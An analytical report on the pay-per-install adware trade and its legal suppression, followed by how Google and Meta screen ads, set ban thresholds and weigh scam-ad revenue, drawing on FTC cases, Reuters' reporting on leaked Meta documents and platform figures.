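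Kotzias and colleagues call 54% a lower bound because they counted only digitally signed programs. But they classed a publisher as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged more than 5% of its sampled files, and they counted every machine that had any program from such a publisher. These publishers included BitTorrent and the download site Softonic, so some of the machines may have had no objectionable software. The figure is a better measure of how many computers had software from companies in this trade than of how many were harmed.

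Symantec's records also show which program had downloaded which. Kotzias and colleagues identified 24 pay-per-install services, which accounted for 7.3 million, or about a quarter, of the 28.6 million downloads of unwanted software that the researchers could trace to a signed program. Unwanted programs installed malware in only 5,586 recorded cases. On this evidence, the commercial trade was largely separate from the distribution of malware, so lessons from suppressing it are less certain to apply to gangs that have no company to sue.

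### The cases against Zango and Direct Revenue

The first serious legal action came before pay-per-install networks became dominant. In 2005 Intermix, then the parent company of MySpace, paid $7.5 million to settle New York's claim that it had installed spyware and adware without consent, according to BetaNews' *New York Sues Pop-up Ad Company* (2006). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, then brought cases against two of the largest adware companies.

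The FTC announced its settlement with Zango in November 2006. Zango's adware had reached US consumers' computers more than 70 million times and displayed more than 6.9 billion pop-ups. The agency alleged that Zango's distributors concealed the adware inside free programs, and that some exploited browser flaws to install it silently. Zango agreed to give up $3 million, obtain express consent before installing anything, and monitor its affiliates and their sub-affiliates. The monitoring duty matters most for intermediaries because it made Zango answerable for distributors it had no direct contract with.

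Zango said that it had retired its older products and had already been using a plain-language consent process for ten months, according to InternetNews' *Zango Settles FTC Adware Charges*. Edelman and Eric Howes, of the security company Sunbelt Software, sent the FTC (2007) recent examples of conduct that they said would violate the settlement. The agency replied on March 7, 2007, and kept the agreement.

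In February 2007, the FTC announced a settlement with Direct Revenue that had similar terms and a $1.5 million payment. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz voted against it. In his dissenting statement, he cited a *BusinessWeek* report that $23 million had gone to the company's owners, and said he would rather risk losing at trial than make an FTC action "just a cost of doing business."

The payments were even smaller relative to the number of installations. New York alleged in its complaint that Direct Revenue's software had been installed more than 150 million times, so the company gave up about one cent per installation, less than the several cents it had paid distributors for each. Zango gave up about four cents per US installation. The FTC did not give Zango's revenue in its announcement.

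The FTC (2007) defended the sum in a letter to Edelman on June 26, 2007. It had weighed the company's income, the risk of losing in court, New York's pending suit and the strength of the order, since any breach could bring large civil penalties. Edelman had pointed out that Direct Revenue's software was no longer available from its own websites, which left the owners with little to fear from future penalties. The agency replied that the software's removal might show the order was deterring unlawful conduct. The company closed within months.

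### Making the advertisers pay

New York sued Direct Revenue in April 2006 and also pursued the companies whose ads it displayed. On January 29, 2007, Attorney General Andrew Cuomo announced settlements with Priceline, Travelocity and Cingular. According to the announcement, published by Government Technology as *Settlements Hold Online Advertisers Responsible for Deceptively Installed Adware*, this was the first time law enforcement had held advertisers responsible for ads displayed through adware. Each company had to investigate how its ads would reach consumers before hiring an adware provider, check again every quarter, and drop any provider that broke the rules. Advertisers could no longer avoid responsibility by placing ads through a media buyer.

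The penalties were a small fraction of what the companies had spent:

| Company | Payment | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Revenue | $1.5 million | $23 million reported to have gone to its owners | 6.5% |
| Priceline | $35,000 | $481,765 paid to Direct Revenue | 7.3% |
| Travelocity | $30,000 | $767,955 paid to Direct Revenue | 3.9% |
| Cingular | $35,000 | $592,172 paid to Direct Revenue | 5.9% |

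Leibowitz praised the New York settlements because adware companies expanded to earn advertisers' money. An advertiser also has a reputation and a local address, which a sub-affiliate usually lacks. The law professor Eric Goldman disputed the settlements' legal basis in *Advertisers Settle NY Anti-Adware Action* (2007), arguing that almost nothing in the law made advertisers liable for the conduct of those who ran their ads. In his view, the three companies settled because a $35,000 check and a few hours of an employee's time each quarter cost far less than a defense.

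The courts gave Goldman some support. In March 2008, Cahn (2008) dismissed New York's suit against the adware company in *People v Direct Revenue, LLC*. That August, in *Affiliate Liability Extravaganza*, Goldman (2008) counted three recent rulings against holding marketers liable for their affiliates, though he noted that defendants often settled such claims anyway. New York had changed three advertisers' contracts but had not established a rule that bound other advertisers.

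The settlements also came late. The payments that the attorney general documented ended in 2005, and Priceline said it had used no adware provider since February 2006, according to ClickZ's *Priceline Responds, NY Conflates Adware and Spyware*. That was two months before the state sued Direct Revenue and almost a year before the settlements became public, so the penalties could not have led Priceline to stop, though the investigation or bad publicity may have.

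### Blocking the software

Security companies could remove adware as long as its makers could not successfully sue them for it. Zango, an adware maker, sued Kaspersky Lab, whose antivirus program blocked its software, and lost in June 2009 in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court held that makers of security software are covered by a part of Section 230 separate from the better-known shield for platforms. This part protects companies that give people the technical means to restrict material that the provider or user considers objectionable.

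The ruling in *Zango v. Kaspersky*, issued two months after Zango closed, allowed a security company to call a program unwanted without having to prove in court that the program was illegal. One of the judges, Raymond Fisher, warned that such broad protection could shelter a company that blocked its competitors. In 2019, in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, the same court held that the immunity does not cover blocking a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons.

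Browser makers had even more influence than antivirus companies, since most downloads passed through their products. In 2014 Google's Safe Browsing began to warn Chrome and Firefox users about downloads that broke Google's policy on unwanted software. Google had a commercial reason to act because, unlike an infected PDF reader, programs that insert or replace ads on web pages compete with the ads Google sells. An earlier study cited by Kotzias and Caballero found injected ads at 5% of the IP addresses visiting Google.

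The networks responded by evading the warnings. Safe Browsing at first checked only program files, so the networks switched to compressed ones. When Google extended its checks, they moved to rarer formats, then to files delivered through Flash, and finally to archives locked with a password that the victim had to type in. Outbrowse's download pages stayed up for a median of 45 minutes, compared with 220 days for OpenCandy's, whose installers Google's policy often allowed.

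### What brought the trade down

The legal cases of 2005 to 2007 coincided with the end of the first generation of adware companies. Within about two years, Direct Revenue faced a federal order, a state suit and a consumer suit, and lost some of its advertisers. The record doesn't show how much each contributed to the company's decline. The decline began before the FTC's order became final, so the investigation is more likely to have been a deterrent than the payment the order required.

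The cases also did not stop others from selling installations. The Spanish operations that Kotzias and Caballero studied started their pay-per-install services in 2010 and 2011, after the FTC had set out its rules on consent. The new networks showed users a consent screen, though an uninformative one, and the business grew for several years. One of the largest networks reported $460 million in revenue in 2014, according to Thomas and colleagues.

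Blocking is the better-supported explanation for the decline. In a seminar abstract on the Spanish study, Kotzias (2017) reported that revenue and profit peaked in 2013 and fell sharply in mid-2014, when several software vendors introduced new defenses. The market did not recover. When a browser blocks a downloader, nobody earns a commission. Prices for American installations barely moved during 2015, which suggests that the networks were selling fewer installations rather than that buyers were offering less for each.

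This evidence still rests on timing. Several vendors acted at about the same time, the accounts cover three operations in one country, and no comparable group of networks escaped the new defenses. Blocking is the most likely main cause, but the data cannot show how much of the fall it explains or which vendor's defenses mattered most. *Zango v. Kaspersky* came five years before the fall, so it cannot have triggered it, though it did remove a legal risk for the American companies doing the blocking.

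The trade survived at a reduced scale and on other devices. On Android phones, services that manufacturers and mobile carriers install before sale can be paid to offer the owner more apps. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) estimates that pay-per-install of all kinds accounted for between 0.1% and 4% of unwanted app installations, compared with about a quarter of traceable downloads on Windows in 2013 and 2014. Because the two figures describe different systems, the gap between them does not measure the trade's decline.

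## How platforms screen ads and decide when to ban an advertiser

An ad platform loses fees when it turns away an advertiser, whereas a browser maker usually loses nothing by blocking a harmful download. If the advertiser was honest, the platform has also hurt a legitimate business. The platform therefore has to decide how sure of fraud it must be before it acts. Google and Meta both make that judgment in stages, from account opening to the appeal of a ban.

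### Before an ad runs

Google looks for fraud before there is any ad to review. Its *Ads Safety Report* for 2024 lists business impersonation and illegitimate payment details among the early signs. The company suspended 39.2 million accounts that year, the vast majority before they had shown an ad. Its systems also consider an account's age, its owner's behavior and the pattern of its campaigns, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Many advertisers must also prove their identity.

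A new advertiser that passes these checks may still reach fewer people at first. In November 2023 Google began limiting impressions for some advertisers without a track record, for instance when an ad refers to a brand and its connection to the advertiser is unclear. *Our 2023 Ads Safety Report* (Lennox, 2024) describes this as a "get-to-know-you" period. The rule suits fake download ads, in which an unknown advertiser offers someone else's program. It is less useful against hijacked accounts like those Bitdefender found, because they came with their owners' good records.

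Google starts reviewing an ad automatically when the advertiser creates or edits it. The review covers the headline, description, search keywords, images, video and landing page, and usually takes no more than one business day, according to Google's *About the ad review process*. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new responsive search ads, in which it combines several headlines and descriptions supplied by the advertiser.

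Software makes most decisions about screening ads and banning advertisers. Google trains its models on human reviewers' past decisions and passes a case to people when it depends on context, such as the account's history. Those decisions then become new training data, as Google's *What happens if you violate our policies* explains. Older models often needed hundreds of thousands of examples to recognize a violation. Lennox wrote that large language models pick up new tactics faster and can, for example, tell a real investment service from a get-rich-quick scheme.

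Meta mostly uses automated tools to check ads before they run, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. The review typically takes no more than 24 hours. It covers an ad's images, text and targeting, and may also cover the landing page. Meta warns that the review may not detect every violation.

Advertisers can defeat the landing page check by cloaking. They can also replace the page after approval, since Google restarts its review when the ad changes, not when the page does.

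### After an ad is live

Both companies can review an ad again while it is running. Google also draws on complaints, consumer reviews, regulators' warnings and other outside sources. These later checks are the most likely to catch software like TamperedChef, which behaved normally for its first 56 days.

User reports should expose what automated checks miss. Google acted on more than four times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, though it gave neither number. Meta's record looks worse, judging by internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described. According to the documents, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, and its goal was to reduce that to 75%.

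Those reports were about messages rather than ads. On ads, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) found that Meta had not given users adequate tools for reporting scams and had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. The findings are preliminary, and Meta rejects them.

A report can also fail because the platform's rules do not cover the scam. Police in Singapore once gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies, so software that applied those policies perfectly would still have allowed about 112 of them. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people impersonating big technology companies.

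### Warnings, strikes and bans

Google's mildest penalty is to disapprove a single ad, which the advertiser can correct and resubmit. For repeated violations of 15 policies, on subjects such as tobacco, clickbait and personal loans, Google uses a strike system, described in its *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations*. The first violation brings a warning. The next brings a strike and stops all the account's ads for at least three days. Another violation within 90 days stops them for at least seven days, and one more within a further 90 days leads to account suspension.

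Malware is not among the 15 policies because Google classes it as an "egregious" violation. According to Google's *Abusing the ad network*, the company suspends an advertiser's accounts as soon as it detects malware, without warning, and does not let the advertiser return. It treats attempts to get around its review systems the same way. For unwanted software, Google gives a warning at least seven days before any suspension, according to its *Unwanted software*. The makers of TamperedChef had earlier promoted OneStart, which security companies classed as potentially unwanted. If Google had agreed with that label, its present rules would have called for a warning first, and the operators could have fixed their ads and continued.

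Google also suspends related accounts, such as those using the same payment method. An advertiser has at least six months to appeal, but Google reinstates accounts only in compelling circumstances, such as when it made a mistake. Some advertisers must verify their identity before they can appeal, and they lose the right to appeal after three failed attempts. Meta also lets advertisers ask for a second review. Its internal documents describe a strike system that is far more forgiving of large spenders. The next section covers that system and the revenue limits on enforcement.

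### What Google's figures count

Google reports the results of its screening each year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Ads blocked or removed for "abusing the ad network" | Over 1 billion | 793 million | 1.29 billion |
| Ads removed under the policies closest to scams | No comparable figure | 415 million | 602 million |
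| Advertiser accounts suspended | 12.7 million | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
| Accounts suspended over scams | No comparable figure | Over 5 million | 4 million |

Scams accounted for about 7% of the ads removed in 2025 and 16% of the suspended accounts. Many of the other ads broke rules such as those on trademarks or the use of personal data.

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* states that, of the 8.3 billion ads the company caught, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. This percentage excludes harmful ads that Google missed, so it would be the same if Google had missed another billion. Up to 1% of the caught ads, or about 83 million, may have appeared to users before Google removed them, and Google does not publish how many people saw them. Elsewhere, the report states that Google blocked over 99% of "policy-violating ads", which readers could easily take to include the ads it missed.

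Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and found 92% of them without a user's report, its spokesman Andy Stone said in response to the European Commission (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). An ad that ran for a week and defrauded hundreds of people counts toward the 92% if none of them reported it, so the percentage rises when reporting is difficult.

Neither company says how many of these ads led to harmful software. Google counts malware ads under "abusing the ad network", which also includes unwanted software, hacked landing pages, cloaking, and text or images altered to evade detection. Malware could account for most of the 1.29 billion ads in that category or very few of them. The categories listed for 2025 add up to only about 5.3 billion ads, so at least 3 billion of the removed ads belong to none of them. Google separately reports malicious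 or unwanted software in its publisher figures, with 19.3 million pages in 2024 and just over 2 million in 2025, but these figures cover websites that carried Google's ads and contained such software, not ads that led people to it.

The 36% fall in suspended accounts between 2024 and 2025 is also hard to interpret. Google attributes it to better targeting, because it suspended fewer honest advertisers by mistake. Fewer attempts by criminals, or more criminals escaping notice, would produce the same fall. The company puts the reduction in wrongful suspensions at 80% but does not publish their number, so they may have fallen from 10% of all suspensions to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. (Because total suspensions also fell, an 80% drop in the number of mistakes lowers their share by only about two thirds.)

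### Where to set the ban threshold

A platform's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, and the platform chooses how high that estimate must be before it bans the advertiser. Call the probability *p*. Let *H* be the cost of letting a fraudster continue, and *V* the cost of banning an honest advertiser. If the platform does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × *H*. If it bans the advertiser, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *V*, since the ban is a mistake only when the advertiser is honest. Banning is the cheaper choice when

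*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

Rearranging gives the ban threshold:

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *H*)

Suppose a fraudster costs the platform $500 in refunds, complaints and lost trust, and a wrongful ban costs it $1,500 in lost business. A ban then has a lower expected cost than doing nothing only if the probability of fraud is above 1,500 / 2,000, or 75%. If an advertiser has a 60% chance of being a fraud, the expected cost is $600 for a ban and $300 for doing nothing, so the platform leaves the account open. At 80%, the expected cost is $300 for a ban and $400 for doing nothing, so the platform closes the account.

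The threshold depends on whose losses go into *H*. If each fraudster also takes $5,000 from users and the platform counts that as its own loss, *H* becomes $5,500 and the threshold drops to about 21%. A platform that ignores its users' losses will tolerate advertisers that it would ban if it had to cover those losses. A wrongful ban may also cost the honest business much more than it costs the platform, and counting the business's losses raises *V* and pushes the threshold back up.

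Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud, according to documents that Reuters obtained. This evidence is about scams and other fraud in general, not harmful software. At that threshold, a wrongful ban counts as much as 19 missed frauds. If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being frauds, all 100 keep their accounts, even though about 90 of them are frauds.

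The figure of 19 depends on Meta's scores being *calibrated*, meaning 95 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 95% are frauds. If only 80 were, the implied ratio would be 4. Reuters did not report that Meta chose the threshold by comparing these costs, so 19 is only the ratio that would make 95% the right threshold.

Instead of banning suspects who fall below the threshold, Meta charges them higher ad prices, which Stone said was meant to make them less competitive in its auctions. If the higher price already keeps out some fraud, a ban prevents less additional harm, and a high threshold is easier to defend. The ratio then compares the damage a ban does to an honest advertiser, beyond that of the higher price, with the fraud the higher price fails to stop. Stone said that Reuters's documents gave a selective view of the company's approach.

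### False alarms and base rates

A *false positive* is an honest ad or advertiser that screening wrongly identifies as bad. The number of false positives depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all ads that are bad.

In a hypothetical example, a filter screens a million ads, of which 1%, or 10,000, are bad. It catches 99% of the bad ads and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the honest ones. Unlike Google's figure, this 99% is a share of all bad ads. The filter catches 9,900 bad ads and misses 100. It also blocks 990 of the 990,000 honest ads. About one in eleven blocked ads is therefore honest, even though the filter blocks only one in a thousand honest ads.

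If one ad in a thousand is bad, a filter that catches 99% of bad ads and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest ones will block 990 bad ads and 999 honest ads out of every million. About half of the ads it blocks are therefore honest. Ads for harmful software are only some of the bad ads, so a filter that looks only for them faces a lower base rate than one that looks for every kind of violation.

A stricter filter can block many more honest ads for each additional bad ad it catches. Suppose a platform screens a million ads, 1% of them bad, and raises detection from 99% to 99.5%, but false alarms rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. It catches 50 more bad ads and blocks 3,960 more honest ones, about 79 for each bad ad. The change is worthwhile only if letting a bad ad run does more than 79 times as much damage as blocking an honest one. That may be true of an infostealer that empties bank accounts, but it is unlikely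 for a misused trademark.

A second check can reduce false alarms without letting many more bad ads through. In the first example, an ad that the filter blocks has a 91% chance of being bad, which is below Meta's threshold. If a second review had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first review's, an ad that failed both would almost certainly be bad. But mistakes are rarely independent, because a cloaked page can get past both reviews and an honest company with an unusual business may look suspicious each time.

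### The honest advertisers' case

Honest advertisers argue that stricter screening penalizes them for other people's fraud. A suspension stops all of an account's ads, and a small company that finds most of its customers through search may have no other good way to reach them. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that appeals used to take days or weeks, during which the business had no active campaigns. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's liaison to advertisers, Ginny Marvin, acknowledged that the process had often been long and unclear and that broad filters had caught compliant businesses.

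In November 2025, Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* admitted that the company sometimes suspends legitimate advertisers by mistake, and reported that it was now resolving 99% of appeals within 24 hours. Complaints have continued. Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads* notes that some British and American advertisers had recently received bulk disapproval notices although they could find no violation.

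The strike system also puts pressure on advertisers who have done nothing wrong. Search Engine Land explains that acknowledging a strike is the quickest way to get ads running again, but the strike then counts toward a possible suspension for the next 90 days. An advertiser that contests the strike cannot run ads until Google decides, so a business that cannot wait may accept a strike it does not deserve.

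New companies have a further complaint, because their new accounts and lack of history count against them. A programmer releasing a first free PDF editor has a new account, a new website and a name nobody recognizes, as did the people behind many fake download sites. Broad screening based on these signs would favor established software companies over legitimate newcomers as well as criminals.

These objections are strongest against permanent bans on weak evidence and weaker against brief delays, because the formula gives a different threshold for each penalty. If holding an ad for a day of extra checks costs an honest advertiser $10, and letting a fraudulent ad run that day costs $500, the platform should hold any ad with more than a 2% chance of being fraudulent. A ban that destroys a business requires much stronger evidence.

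Faster appeals also weaken the case against strict screening. If a mistaken suspension lasts a day instead of three weeks, *V* falls and so does the ban threshold. But this holds only if appeals correct mistakes, since a wrong decision upheld within 24 hours harms the advertiser no less than one upheld after a month. Google publishes how quickly it answers appeals but not how many succeed.

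## What enforcement costs the platform

Platforms seldom disclose the costs that determine their ban thresholds. The main exception is Meta, whose internal documents leaked. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described the documents, which the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes later honored the series and republished it. The documents cover scams and banned products in general, and Reuters reported no separate figures for harmful software.

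### What the ads bring in

Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, but he would not give it.

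Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said at an advertising conference in London in early 2026 that "real scams" might have accounted for 3% to 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $5 billion to $7 billion, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). She said the 10% estimate also covered suspicious ads that Meta could not be sure were fraudulent, and ads from honest businesses that scammers appeared to have copied.

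Amin's range is close to a figure in the leaked documents. By late 2024, Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, which carry clear signs of fraud. It showed these ads about 15 billion times a day, so it earned roughly $1.28 per thousand showings. By either estimate Meta was earning billions from fraud, and the dispute is mainly about the other $9 billion or so, which covers banned goods and ads whose status is less certain.

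In November 2024, Meta's staff also estimated that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to come from a well-known brand or public figure. That is again $7 billion a year, so the two categories probably overlap heavily, and adding them would count much of the money twice.

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, about what it earned every 52 days from ads with higher legal risk. Its staff concluded that six months' revenue from those ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation rather than volunteer to vet advertisers more closely. Stone denied that this was company policy.

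Comparing fines with revenue overstates what Meta would lose by removing the ads, because the next bidder takes the space. If honest ads replaced 80% of the $7 billion, removing the scams would cost Meta $1.4 billion a year, still more than the largest fine it expected. If they replaced 90%, the cost would be $700 million a year, less than a $1 billion fine. Honest ads evidently don't replace all the revenue, since Meta has told investors that its work against illicit advertising reduces revenue and that the future effect may be material. The documents Reuters described do not show how large that reduction is.

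### Limits on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the Meta team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge urged caution and pointed out that the allowance had to cover lost revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Stone told Reuters that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

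One of Meta's actions supports him. In 2025 the company removed four fraudulent campaigns that had brought in a combined $67 million a month, half of the six-month allowance. If Meta had counted all of that revenue as a loss against this team's allowance, the four removals would have used it up in two months. Either Meta subtracted what replacement ads earned, or the limit was less strict than the manager's words suggest.

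Meta planned to reduce its income from violating ads gradually. In October 2024 executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with what they called a moderate approach, which concentrated on countries where they feared that regulators would soon act. After the meeting they settled on yearly targets for the share of revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods:

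| | Target share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 2024 (estimate) | 10.1% |
| End of 2025 | 7.3% |
| End of 2026 | 6% |
| 2027 | 5.8% |

Because the targets are shares of Meta's revenue, the income can fall much more slowly than the share when revenue grows. Meta's revenue was $164.5 billion in 2024 and passed $200 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). A 10.1% share in 2024 is $16.6 billion, and the first target, 7.3% in 2025, is at least $14.6 billion. Meeting that target would have reduced the share by 28% but the income by no more than about 12%.

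Meta also tolerated more violations from advertisers who spent more. According to documents that Reuters reviewed, a small advertiser had to be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access.

In the earlier example, a wrongful ban cost the platform $1,500 and a fraudster cost it $500, so the ban threshold was 75%. If a larger account spends ten times as much, a wrongful ban costs $15,000, and the threshold rises to about 97% if a fraudster still costs $500. But a fraudster who buys ten times as many ads also reaches about ten times as many people. If the fraudster's cost to the platform grows in proportion, the threshold returns to 75%. Greater leniency for large accounts therefore makes sense only if the platform bears little of the extra harm, or if its software makes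 more mistakes about large advertisers.

### Penalty bids

In 2024 Meta began making advertisers it suspected of deception, but who fell below its threshold for a ban, pay more than honest advertisers to win ad auctions. Its staff called this method *penalty bids*.

Suppose that two honest advertisers bid $6 and $5 for a thousand showings, and that a suspect must outbid its closest rival by 50%. To beat the $6 bid, it now has to offer at least $9. The outcome depends on how much the suspect is willing to pay (ignoring the extra cent a winner pays to beat the runner-up):

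| Policy | Suspect bids $10 | Suspect bids $8 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Suspect wins and pays $6 | Suspect wins and pays $6 |
| 50% penalty | Suspect wins and pays $9 | Honest rival wins and pays $5.33 |
| Ban | Honest rival wins and pays $5 | Honest rival wins and pays $5 |

In the second case, the honest rival pays $5.33 because that is the lowest bid the suspect's $8 cannot beat by 50%. The penalty raises the platform's revenue by $3 when the suspect bids $10 and lowers it by 67 cents when the suspect bids $8. If every suspect bid either $10 or $8, the penalty would reduce the platform's revenue only if more than nine out of eleven bid $8.

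Stone told Reuters that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. In the example, revenue falls when the penalty drives most suspects out of the auction, so the result supports Meta's claim that it wanted to make them less competitive. According to the internal documents, however, Meta would also earn more from the scam ads it still sold.

Penalty bids make a later ban more expensive for the platform. Without a penalty, banning the suspect who bids $10 reduces the platform's income from $6 to $5. With a penalty, the same ban reduces it from $9 to $5, a loss four times as large. The suspects who remain are those who can afford the penalty, and fraudsters who take more from each victim can generally afford more. The platform keeps the extra money, and the victims receive nothing. Honest companies that the software flags as suspicious also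 pay the penalty.

Meta applied the policy to Beijing Tengze Technology, which was on its list of the top 200 advertisers worldwide. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta said that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze but did not say when. Reporters who looked for the company's registered address found a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, but no such address.

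### The crackdown in China

China blocks its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these advertisers in 2024, more than a tenth of its total revenue. The company calculated that about 19% of this money, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It believed that about a quarter of all such ads on its platforms came from China.

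In 2024 Meta set up a special team to reduce fraud from China, and in the second half of the year the share of its Chinese revenue that came from ads violating its rules fell from 19% to 9%. At 2024 revenue, that drop is worth about $1.8 billion a year, before counting revenue from any replacement ads. According to a late-2024 document quoted by Reuters, managers then asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, ended a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, the violating share had risen to about 16%.

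Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He said Zuckerberg had told the staff working on scams to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish Zuckerberg's role. In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads into line with those from other countries and aimed instead to keep China's share of global harm constant. Stone described this as a choice to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

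The episode shows that Meta could halve the violating share of this revenue within six months, so the earlier 19% was not the lowest level its technology allowed. It is weaker evidence of the team's own effect, because Meta ended the team, the freeze and the other measures at about the same time. Chinese advertisers may also have changed their behavior for other reasons.

Part of the problem was how Meta sold ads in China. It relied on 11 large agencies, which it paid a commission of roughly 10%, to find advertisers and run their ads through agency accounts. Meta gave these accounts a protection it called "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". When software flagged one of their ads, Meta left it running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta's staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to get the mass exposure they wanted.

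This kind of protection has a legitimate purpose, since automated systems make mistakes and an agency's account may include many honest businesses. But Meta could have paused a flagged ad during the review, which would have cost an honest advertiser a few days of sales. Leaving the ad running instead exposed viewers to possible harm until the review ended.

The large agencies also shared their accounts with smaller ones, whose advertisers had no direct contact with Meta. Meta therefore knew little more about these customers than DoubleClick knew about the advertisers behind its resellers in 2011. One official partner, Yinolink, promised clients an 80% lower chance of suspension than with regular agents. For a test described in a later section, a reporter rented agency accounts and paid no more than $30 to set up each one.

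Meta stopped verifying new Chinese ad agencies in 2023 because of the harm they caused. Late in 2024 it let in 4,000 second-tier agencies that it had previously suspended, according to Fortune (2025). These agencies brought in revenue at a rate of $240 million a year, and Meta determined that about half came from ads that broke its rules. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company restored the freeze before the year ended because of the misconduct.

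In May 2025, Meta staff sampled Chinese ads and found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in one month. More than 75% of that spending had come through accounts with partner protection. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high." Staff proposed closing only the worst accounts, which brought in $2.8 million a month, after checking that colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object. They expected the advertisers to move to accounts that stayed open, so that Meta would recover the revenue. Stone told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

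Early in 2025, Meta began paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads, though many appear to have carried on as before. A lower commission still rewards an agency for each bad ad. If its rate falls from 10% to 8%, an agency earns $80,000 instead of $100,000 on $1 million of scam ads, but it would earn nothing by refusing them. To make refusing them more profitable, Meta would have to take back money the agency had already earned or end the partnership. Stone said that Meta has cut off some Chinese agencies, and that over 18 months its systems blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before users saw them.

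### Reasons to enforce

Scams both add to a platform's income and threaten it. According to Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), they "undermine trust in our entire advertising ecosystem", which the company's business model depends on. Honest advertisers get less for their money when users stop trusting the ads around theirs.

In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. Ordinary victims had less commercial influence, unless enough of them stopped using the platform. The same pattern may apply to harmful software. An ad for a fake copy of a well-known program gives that program's maker a reason to complain. TamperedChef's PDF editor didn't imitate another product, so no other software maker had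 that reason.

Enforcement also competed with other uses of Meta's money. By 2023 the company had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands and told safety staff to limit their use of computing resources, which it wanted for virtual reality and AI. Stone told Reuters that Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

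Potential legal costs have grown since the documents leaked. When Meta's staff compared revenue with penalties in 2024, they considered fines of up to $1 billion. Another internal analysis put the cost at as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made the company liable for its users' scam losses. The European Commission's preliminary finding of December 3, 2026 could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, though any fine may be far lower. The Commission reported that millions of deceptive ads had appeared billions of times in the European Union.

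Rhode Island's lawsuit would change the calculation more directly. The state sued Meta on October 22, 2026, relying partly on the Reuters documents, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. It is seeking penalties, refunds for consumers, and Meta's profits from the ads. A fixed fine can be smaller than the income from breaking the rules, but an order to return the profits takes that income away, at least for the ads the case covers. Neither the Commission nor Rhode Island has yet won a final decision.

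### What Meta's newer figures show

Meta has answered the Reuters reports mostly with evidence of its own enforcement. In December 2025 it announced that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months. Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee quoted by PPC Land, objected that reports can also fall when filing them is tedious and people give up. Meta's record of rejecting valid reports about scam messages makes this plausible, though it doesn't prove that people gave up reporting scam ads.

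When it rejected the Commission's findings in December 2026, Meta again cited the 159 million scam ads it had removed in 2025 and said it had also taken down 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. The 159 million removed ads can't be compared directly with the 15 billion daily showings in the leaked documents, because each removed ad may have been shown many times or not at all.

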